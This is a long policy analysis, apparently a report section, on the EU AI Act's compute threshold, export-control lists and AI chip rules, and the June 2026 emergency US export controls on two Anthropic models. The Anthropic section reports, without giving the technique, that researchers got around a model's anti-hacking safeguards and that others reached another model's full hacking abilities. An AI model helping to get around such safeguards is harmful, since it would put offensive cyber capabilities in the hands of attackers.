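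By early December 2026, the Commission's public pages appeared to show no alerts or designations. The Commission also appeared not to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires it to publish and keep up to date. An alert could have gone unannounced, since the panel's publication rules do not mention alerts, but a designation ought to appear on the list. Six months is a short time for a new panel, so the absence of published alerts is little evidence of how well alerts will work. So sixteen months after the duties began, there was no public record of the Commission using designation, the Act's main answer to powerful models trained with little compute.

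### A duty to update without a date

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" change the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. This is a duty, but no date or defined event triggers it, and the Commission decides when a change is necessary. In an FAQ, the European Commission (2025) described the yearly review of the high-risk list as an obligation but said it "can" adapt the compute threshold.

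The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could call for a change. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes compute cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Because these reasons conflict, the Commission could spend a long time studying the question without clearly breaching its duty.

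In spring 2025 a Commission spokesman said that the threshold should be adjusted over time. That July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would tell governments its plan to update the threshold at the AI Board meeting on 18 September. The Commission wanted to keep the change separate from its wider package to simplify digital rules, and could do so through a delegated act. On 10 October the Joint Research Centre published the study by Erben and colleagues, who recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, with the option of an earlier review.

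LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from early February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note "de-prioritised" work on the systemic-risk criteria, though it was unclear whether that ruled out action in 2026. In April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

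The simplification package became law in July 2026, and the threshold is unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began the following week. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold. Even if it adopted one that month, Parliament and the Council would normally have until March 2027 to object.

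The Commission had kept the threshold out of the package, presumably to avoid reopening a sensitive number in political negotiations. This proved slower. The package became law about eight months after it was proposed, while the threshold had still not changed sixteen months after the planned briefing became public. A staff shortage may also explain the delay. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's AI Act enforcement.

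The delay affects developers whether they want the threshold raised or lowered. Erben and colleagues advise regulators to publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, so that a rule change does not surprise developers in the middle of a training run. A drawback of reviewing twice a year is that companies could time their projects, or what they disclose about them, to influence the result.

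### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI's count of 33 models includes none released after mid-2025, so the number at the end of 2026 is higher. Epoch could not rule out another 22. Only nine of the 33 have what it calls high-precision estimates. Developers often disclose too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch inferred the compute of many others from benchmark scores. When Epoch checked this method against models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model that Epoch puts at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, such as Mistral Large, could be on either side of the threshold.

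Epoch estimates compute for 25 of the 33 models, and only two of those exceed 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. If the Commission had raised the threshold tenfold in mid-2025, the other 23 would have fallen below it.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projects how many notable models will pass 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Its median scenario extends past trends. The conservative scenario assumes that investment levels off once the computing clusters then under construction are finished, and the aggressive scenario assumes that investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and spend accordingly.

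| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

These projections leave out models that never become public, and count a model and its later refinements once. Forecasts for the EU's actual threshold are even less certain. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. A range that wide is little help to the AI Office in planning its staffing, which is a good argument for the Commission to publish its own list.

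### Whether to raise it

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi. Epoch puts both Mistral models on its list below 10^26 FLOP, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25. The industry paper in the German lobby register asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before the duties began in August 2025, arguing that the existing number covered a broader range of less capable models than legislators had intended. It also objected that a small company could become responsible for a systemic-risk model by slightly modifying a model just below the threshold, because the combined compute could exceed it, even if the change only improved the model's safety.

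Erben and colleagues reached the same number by asking how many models a regulator can examine properly. They think compute thresholds work best for picking out the ten to twenty most advanced models, and that 10^25 FLOP captures too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They add that a dangerous model may stop being dangerous as society adapts, for instance by using newer AI to defend against the misuse of older AI.

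If the aim is to follow the frontier, though, 10^26 FLOP is probably already too low. Erben and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute used to train notable models between 2018 and 2024. If that rate continued, training compute grew by a factor of 64 to 125 in the three years after December 2023, and a threshold in the same position relative to the frontier would now be around 10^27 FLOP. At that pace, compute grows tenfold about every year and a half, so the threshold would soon need raising again.

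The case against raising the threshold rests on efficient models such as DeepSeek's. None of the 33 models on Epoch's list is from DeepSeek, so the threshold was already missing the company that the Commission had cited as a reason to reconsider it. A higher threshold would miss more companies like it. Because algorithms have improved since 2023, raising the threshold to 10^26 would also exclude models more capable than those legislators had in mind when they wrote the Act.

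Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of the class. If it is meant to show regulators what is coming next, it should contain only the newest and largest models, and the threshold should rise with them. If it is meant to cover every model that is dangerous enough, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, and the class will keep growing. The Act supports the first reading by defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. But the duties exist because of possible harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and the release of a better model does not make an older one less able to cause harm.

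Measuring capabilities directly would avoid some of this. The industry paper calls capability evaluations the best metric in principle, but states that benchmarks do not yet offer enough legal certainty, because models quickly reach the top scores and testers keep replacing the tests. It proposes capability tests as an optional alternative to compute. But if developers may choose the measure, most will presumably choose whichever keeps their model out of the class. The Commission can set the tests itself, since Article 51(3) already directs it to add benchmarks and indicators when necessary. One of the five studies that the Joint Research Centre (2025) published alongside the one on compute proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities.

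Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold and deal with efficient models by other means, lowering it only as a last resort. They note that classification by compute does not have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate models that the threshold misses. This is sound as long as the Commission does so. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, whereas designation depends on officials finding the model, gathering evidence and defending a decision that the company may contest. If the Commission raised the threshold before showing that it could designate models, the extra duties would immediately stop applying to models between the old and new thresholds, and the Act would not require anyone to look at them again.

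## Routine updates to export control lists

Unlike the EU's compute threshold, export control lists have had a regular review date for about thirty years. Every December, governments agree on changes to a shared list of sensitive goods, and each then writes them into its own law. The lists were designed for goods such as machine tools and lasers, but the United States has also used its list to control AI chips and, nominally for 22 months, the most advanced AI models.

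### How an entry works

An export control list names the goods, software and technical knowledge that a company may need a government licence to send abroad. An entry usually describes an item, sets a technical limit above which the control applies, and gives a reason for control, such as national security. The reason helps determine which destinations require a licence.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American list, called the Commerce Control List. It sorts items into ten categories and five product groups, according to *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, where "3" stands for electronics and "A" for equipment. The entry's technical limit is based on computing performance, and the main reason for control is regional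 stability. Items that match no entry are classed as EAR99 and generally need no licence unless the buyer, use or destination is prohibited.

### The yearly Wassenaar cycle

Many entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the group's founders agreed in December 1995 to create it as the successor to COCOM, the committee through which Western countries had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc.

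Member states propose changes during the year, and an Experts Group works on the technical wording. The plenary meeting in December adopts the changes that every member accepts. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updated entries on lasers and imaging sensors, among others. Members also removed controls on some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. Scheduled reviews can lead to removals like these, which an incident would hardly have prompted.

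The shared list has no legal force until each member adopts it. BIS took about five and a half months to adopt the 2014 changes, which it published in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015). It took longer to adopt the changes from the 2015, 2017 and 2019 plenaries.

| Wassenaar plenary | Main US rule published | Months between |
|---|---|---|
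| December 2014 | 21 May 2015 | 5½ |
| December 2015 | 20 September 2016 | 9½ |
| December 2017 | 24 October 2018 | 10½ |
| December 2019 | 29 March 2021 | 16 |

BIS had already adopted six of the 2019 changes in October 2020, so the last figure overstates the delay for the items it considered most urgent. Staffing may explain part of the trend. GAO found that the BIS branch that writes rules and reviews licence applications had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although its work had grown considerably.

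The EU updates its list more regularly. The European Commission amends its dual-use list by delegated act, and Parliament and the Council have two months to object, compared with three under the AI Act. The Commission adopted its 2024 update on 5 September and published it on 7 November, and it announced the 2026 update on 14 September. The 2025 update took effect in November 2025 and carried over the Wassenaar list of December 2024, according to the official *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). A change agreed under Wassenaar therefore reaches European companies about eleven months later. If officials first become worried about a technology in January, they can agree a control that December at the earliest, and it will apply in the EU the following November, nearly two years after they noticed the problem.

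### A faulty entry on hacking tools

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added an entry on "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's defences to extract data or take control. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. However, the entry also covered technology for developing such software, including knowledge that security researchers need to share when they warn a foreign company about a flaw in its product.

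The EU put the entry into law at the end of 2014. BIS instead published a proposal in May 2015 and asked for comments. Researchers and technology companies objected so strongly that the US government decided in March 2016 to renegotiate the entry. It did not get everything it wanted at that year's plenary. In December 2017, four years after adopting the original text, the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyberattack response.

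The EU adopted the correction in December 2018, so the faulty wording was in force there for four years. BIS adopted most of the 2017 changes in ten and a half months, but its rule on intrusion software did not take effect until March 2022, more than eight years after the first agreement.

The error was slow to fix because the consensus rule requires the same unanimous support for a correction as for a new entry. The faulty text never entered US law because the United States usually asks for comments before adopting new controls, but this also left the country without such a control on spyware for those eight years.

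### Smaller groups since 2022

Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it can block any addition. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a Russian veto prevented members from agreeing on several proposed controls, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The yearly updates continued, but with fewer changes. In the preamble to its 2025 list update, the European Commission wrote that the export control regimes made few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour had made agreement difficult.

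Governments responded by agreeing on controls in smaller groups. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment after talks with the United States. In September 2024 BIS added controls on quantum computers and chipmaking tools, but exempted destinations that had adopted equivalent controls from licensing. The exemption gives other countries a reason to copy the rules without requiring anyone's consent.

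The EU took longer to change course. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* cites a Financial Times report that the Commission's recent update was its first without international consensus since the invasion. The Commission argued that common EU controls are more effective than separate national lists and let companies compete on equal terms.

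The 2026 update goes further in the same direction. It combines decisions of the international regimes with extra commitments that EU members accepted within the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). It adds some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting chipmaking masks, almost four years after the United States began restricting AI chips.

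Smaller groups can act without Russia, but their controls bind fewer countries, so buyers have more places to look for substitutes. These controls work best where a few countries make nearly all of a product, as with the most advanced chipmaking tools. Software is harder to control this way because companies in many countries can write it.

### Emerging technologies and temporary entries

To control new technologies faster, the US Congress passed Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and to control their export. Officials from several departments first propose candidates. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title requires them to consider how a control would affect the technology's development in the United States and whether it would limit the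 technology's spread abroad, and to invite public comment. The Commerce Department then sets the controls, and the government tries to persuade the international regimes to adopt them too. Commerce can also impose interim controls, for instance by telling one company that it needs a licence, a power it used in June 2026 against two Anthropic models.

The process started slowly. In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on a list of broad fields that included AI, and in August 2020 it asked about foundational technologies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), which advises Congress, criticised the pace. Almost four years after the Act, BIS had not identified any foundational technologies, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law. In a later notice that also proposed controls on four toxins, BIS stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational", expecting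 this to speed up its rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*.

BIS does not appear to publish a running total of section 1758 controls. GAO counted ten reports to Congress on the subject but gave no number of technologies. BIS rules published in 2019, 2020 and 2022 controlled fifteen emerging technologies, in batches of five, six and four. The Wassenaar members had already agreed to control all fifteen, so for these items at least, the section 1758 process was no faster than the Wassenaar process.

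A second tool, the 0Y521 series, lets BIS control an item before it has a permanent entry. BIS created the series in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012). The Commerce Department, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, must find that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies control. Exporters then need a licence to export the item anywhere except Canada.

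Each classification lapses after one year, and the item drops into EAR99 unless BIS acts. BIS can extend the control twice, by a year each time, but only if the government has already proposed a control to an international regime. For any extension beyond three years, the head of BIS must find that it serves national security or foreign policy. The expiry date works as a scheduled review that ends the control by default, whereas an ordinary entry stays in place until officials change it.

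BIS has used the series for at least four kinds of item and, judging by the numbering, probably a few earlier ones. The whole control list had about 500 entries in 2012.

- **Folding aircraft wings.** BIS temporarily controlled software and technology for these systems. The 2014 Wassenaar plenary agreed a permanent control, which BIS adopted in May 2015.
- **An epoxy that hides components from X-rays.** BIS added it in November 2015, as the Federal Register (2015) records, and the control lapsed a year later.
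- **Targets for producing tritium**, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. BIS added them in August 2016 and moved them to another classification in April 2018.
- **Software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images.** BIS added it in January 2020 and extended the control twice. It lapsed in January 2023.

The satellite software is the closest the series has come to AI. The two extensions mean the government had proposed an international control, and the lapse suggests it failed to get one or gave up. In June 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still listed the epoxy and the software, but both entries had expired, so the series controlled nothing. That month, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), discussing the Anthropic letters, suggested that BIS could use the series to publish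 technical limits for worrying AI models, so that every developer would know which models were controlled.

### AI chips and the limits they were designed around

BIS has updated its limits on AI chips much more often than once a year. Its first rule, on 7 October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is roughly the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

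By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but connections of 400 gigabytes per second. It was legal to sell because it did not meet the second condition for control. BIS did not close the gap until October 2023, when *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and made a score of 4,800 enough by itself. The rule also added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, so that buyers could not get around the limit by combining many small, powerful chips. A lower tier of controls covered chips with a score of at least 2,400, except the least dense, and chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

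Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 were just under both limits. Its fast memory, which the limits did not measure, made it good at running models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, one of the new restrictions covered in Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). In July it said it would grant the licences after all.

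| Date | Main changes to US chip controls | Months since previous |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on AI chips for China | – |
| October 2023 | Connection test dropped, density test added | 12 |
| April 2024 | Corrections to technical details | 6 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | 8 |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing (AI Diffusion Rule) and checks on chip factories | 1 |
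| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | 3 |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule | 1 |
| January 2026 | Easier licensing for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 | 8 |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access and five more countries | 10 |

The eight changes after the first rule came about six months apart on average. None followed a fixed timetable, and not all tightened the rules. The January 2026 change let officials consider licences for the H200 case by case instead of presuming that they would refuse, although the chip's score is more than three times the 2023 limit. The government had changed its mind about the trade, even though the chips were no less useful to an army.

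The November 2026 rule closed a much older gap. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in a data centre in another country. This had been possible since the first chip limits appeared, 49 months before BIS acted.

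Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is a combined computing power score of 12 million, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between sites. It also covers a data centre that takes on such customers later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence.

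BIS also imposed licensing for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk that chips would be diverted from there. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it let the Commerce Secretary designate more countries after consulting other officials. This should make the next addition faster, but less predictable for companies in countries that might be added.

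An event seems to have prompted BIS to issue the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Morrison Foerster mentions worldwide attention to the diversion of chips to China and the prospect of intense congressional scrutiny. According to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for a BIS regulation.

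BIS usually puts chip rules into force before it has considered public comments. GAO's *Commerce Implemented Advanced Semiconductor Rules and Took Steps to Address Compliance Challenges* reports that one reason was to stop buyers from stockpiling. BIS made the same argument about the X-ray epoxy in 2015, writing that advance notice might lead people to speed up their orders. The argument is strong for goods that customers can order in bulk and store. It does not apply to remote access, which nobody can stockpile, although a customer could rush to train a model before the rule took effect. Acting first also means that companies discover mistakes when the rule already binds them, whereas they found the mistakes in the intrusion software rule while it was still a draft.

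### The control on model weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added AI models to the control list. Its new entry, 4E091, covered the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and BIS would have refused applications by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). An exception would have let companies based in the United States and close allies make many transfers without a licence.

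The entry excluded models whose weights were already public and closed models below the compute limit, as the law firm King & Spalding noted. Controlling the export of published weights would achieve little, since anyone can download them. But excluding them meant the entry would lose much of its value once a published model caught up with the controlled ones. By Epoch AI's count, the entry would have covered very few models at first.

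Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule, after protests from industry and US allies. The department told officials not to enforce it, and BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Thompson Hine (2025).

The formal withdrawal came eighteen months later, in the November 2026 rule. Until then, the published regulations still contained a worldwide control on model weights that the government had said it would not enforce. Morrison Foerster wrote that companies were unsure which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied, since some parts repeated earlier BIS guidance.

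The November rule removed 4E091 without replacing it with another entry for model weights. BIS now tries to limit what Chinese companies can train by controlling chips and the computing power those companies rent. The government had already turned to private letters in June to control finished models. Each letter imposes a licence requirement on one company and sets no published limit that other developers could check their own models against.

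## The emergency export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that night, and the department withdrew the requirement eighteen days later. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, described the episode as the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

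### How an is-informed letter works

In an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for a specified export. The export regulations describe dangerous uses and users, such as military intelligence agencies in China or Russia, in general terms. If BIS, the department's export control agency, judges that there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching them, it can write to the seller, and the licence requirement applies at once. Because the letter applies existing regulations to one company, BIS does not have to publish it, invite comments or show that the product exceeds a technical limit.

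Is-informed letters do not need the agreement of other departments either. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through that review and that the Anthropic letter had not, S&P Global (2026) reported in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter.

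According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department sends such letters fairly regularly to companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. It keeps the letters private and often follows them with public restrictions. The June letter was far broader, covering foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff.

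According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on both the power to impose interim controls under Section 1758, the law on emerging technologies, and the regulation on military intelligence. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that an export control expert said the department had never used the Section 1758 power before.

### From release to withdrawal

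Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and senior officials heard about it. Officials called Anthropic on Friday 12 June. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said officials gave no details on the first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Lutnick cited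 the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply.

Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Both models were offline by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

| Date | Event | Fable 5 available to | Mythos 5 available to |
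|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | First letter requires a licence | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Second letter exempts chosen organisations | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Third letter withdraws the controls | No customers | US institutions approved on 26 June |
| 1 July | Anthropic reopens general access | The public | US institutions, with other partners to follow |

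The controls lasted 18 days, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for about 19. During that time, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because officials could choose who used it, which they could not do with a public chatbot. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the institutions in the second letter included major companies and government agencies. Semafor had also reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A list of approved users addresses that concern directly, which a better safeguard on Fable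 5 would not do.

Anthropic accepted three conditions for the withdrawal of the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It must look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

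It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

### The dispute over the evidence

The administration maintained that the danger was serious and that Anthropic had not dealt with it. David Sacks, who had been the White House's lead official on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. A senior official told Fox Business that the government had lost trust in the company because of its "recklessness". Several of the outlet's sources said officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies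 had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

Anthropic disputed most of this. The source close to the company said that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and had never refused to fix anything. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic later tested other models on the weaknesses described in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too.

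Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness, but the administration has not published an assessment of how large it thought the weakness was. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard.

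On the public evidence, the letter looks like a false alarm. If weaker models could do the same things, blocking Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But that evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which had the most to lose, and Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials who learn on a Friday that somebody has got past the safeguards on the same underlying model cannot know by that evening how far the failure goes. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export control lawyer Loveless, sets out the case for stopping the export first in that situation and settling the technical merits later.

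This argument justifies the first few days of the controls better than the two weeks that followed. Anthropic had compared the reported findings with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the evening of 12 June, and a government laboratory could have repeated the comparison over the weekend. Officials may have kept the controls in place to obtain the wider commitments on future models, which had little to do with the bypass.

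An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the government made the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein noted that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the letter. With a published test, outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic's models exceeded a limit that its competitors' models did not. Just Security suggested that the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat publicly.

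### Whether the letter was lawful

Most of the legal doubts concern whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. When a customer in Canada queries Fable 5, the model stays on a server in the United States. BIS had long advised that remote use of software, like renting computing power, was not an export if the provider handed over no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Mayer Brown reads as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

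The government has some possible responses. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework "facially plausible" and suggested that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for a cyberattack tool, for example. That would be a reason to control dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, the government would still have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop them. Controlling the weights would be simpler, since they are plainly technology, but ordinary users never receive them.

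Another possible argument for treating access to a model as an export is that users can copy the model's abilities by asking it an enormous number of questions and training a new model on the replies, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the compiled version that a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes do this, yet export rules do not treat giving the compiled version to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Distillation is also laborious, so it would be odd to treat it more strictly.

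The regulation on military intelligence is also a poor fit. It concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign national, and according to the Harvard essay, Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The four members of Congress read Section 1758 as requiring consultation between departments and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology, and they asked on what basis the department had skipped those steps. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the department, thought the letter was "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

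Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the letter set aside. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. An emergency measure that lasts 18 days can easily end before a judge rules on it, so the legal question may stay open until the government imposes similar controls again. Until then, most companies will not want to test the question by ignoring a letter that threatens prosecution.

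### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, then decides which models count as a "covered frontier model". The order gives no definition or numerical threshold, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will qualify.

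The order also directs officials to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would then choose those partners together. The president expressly ruled out reading these provisions as authority to require licensing or preclearance of new models.

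The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions gaps in a voluntary system, including developers that decline to take part, criteria that are too narrow, and reviews too short to find the risks. Kessler suggested how the administration might handle the first gap when a member of Congress asked whether it could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if developers do not follow the order's pathway.

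OpenAI took that pathway on 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, when it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It limited the release at the government's request and called this a short-term step towards wider release. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI also said it did not believe this kind of process should become the "long-term default". The limits lasted about two weeks. De Mooy (2026) observed in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that nobody had defined when the review period started, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended.

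Critics across the political spectrum think the administration has created licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". They are mostly right about the effect. A developer can legally refuse an early review, but after June it has to consider that BIS could block its model within hours of release. One important difference is that a licensing law, unlike the order, would have to state who needs a licence and how to get one.

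The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished, but it would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, Hale (2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*) reported a lawsuit over the secrecy. Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right also asked for the document that month, and that the large companies had read it while open-source developers had largely been left out. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

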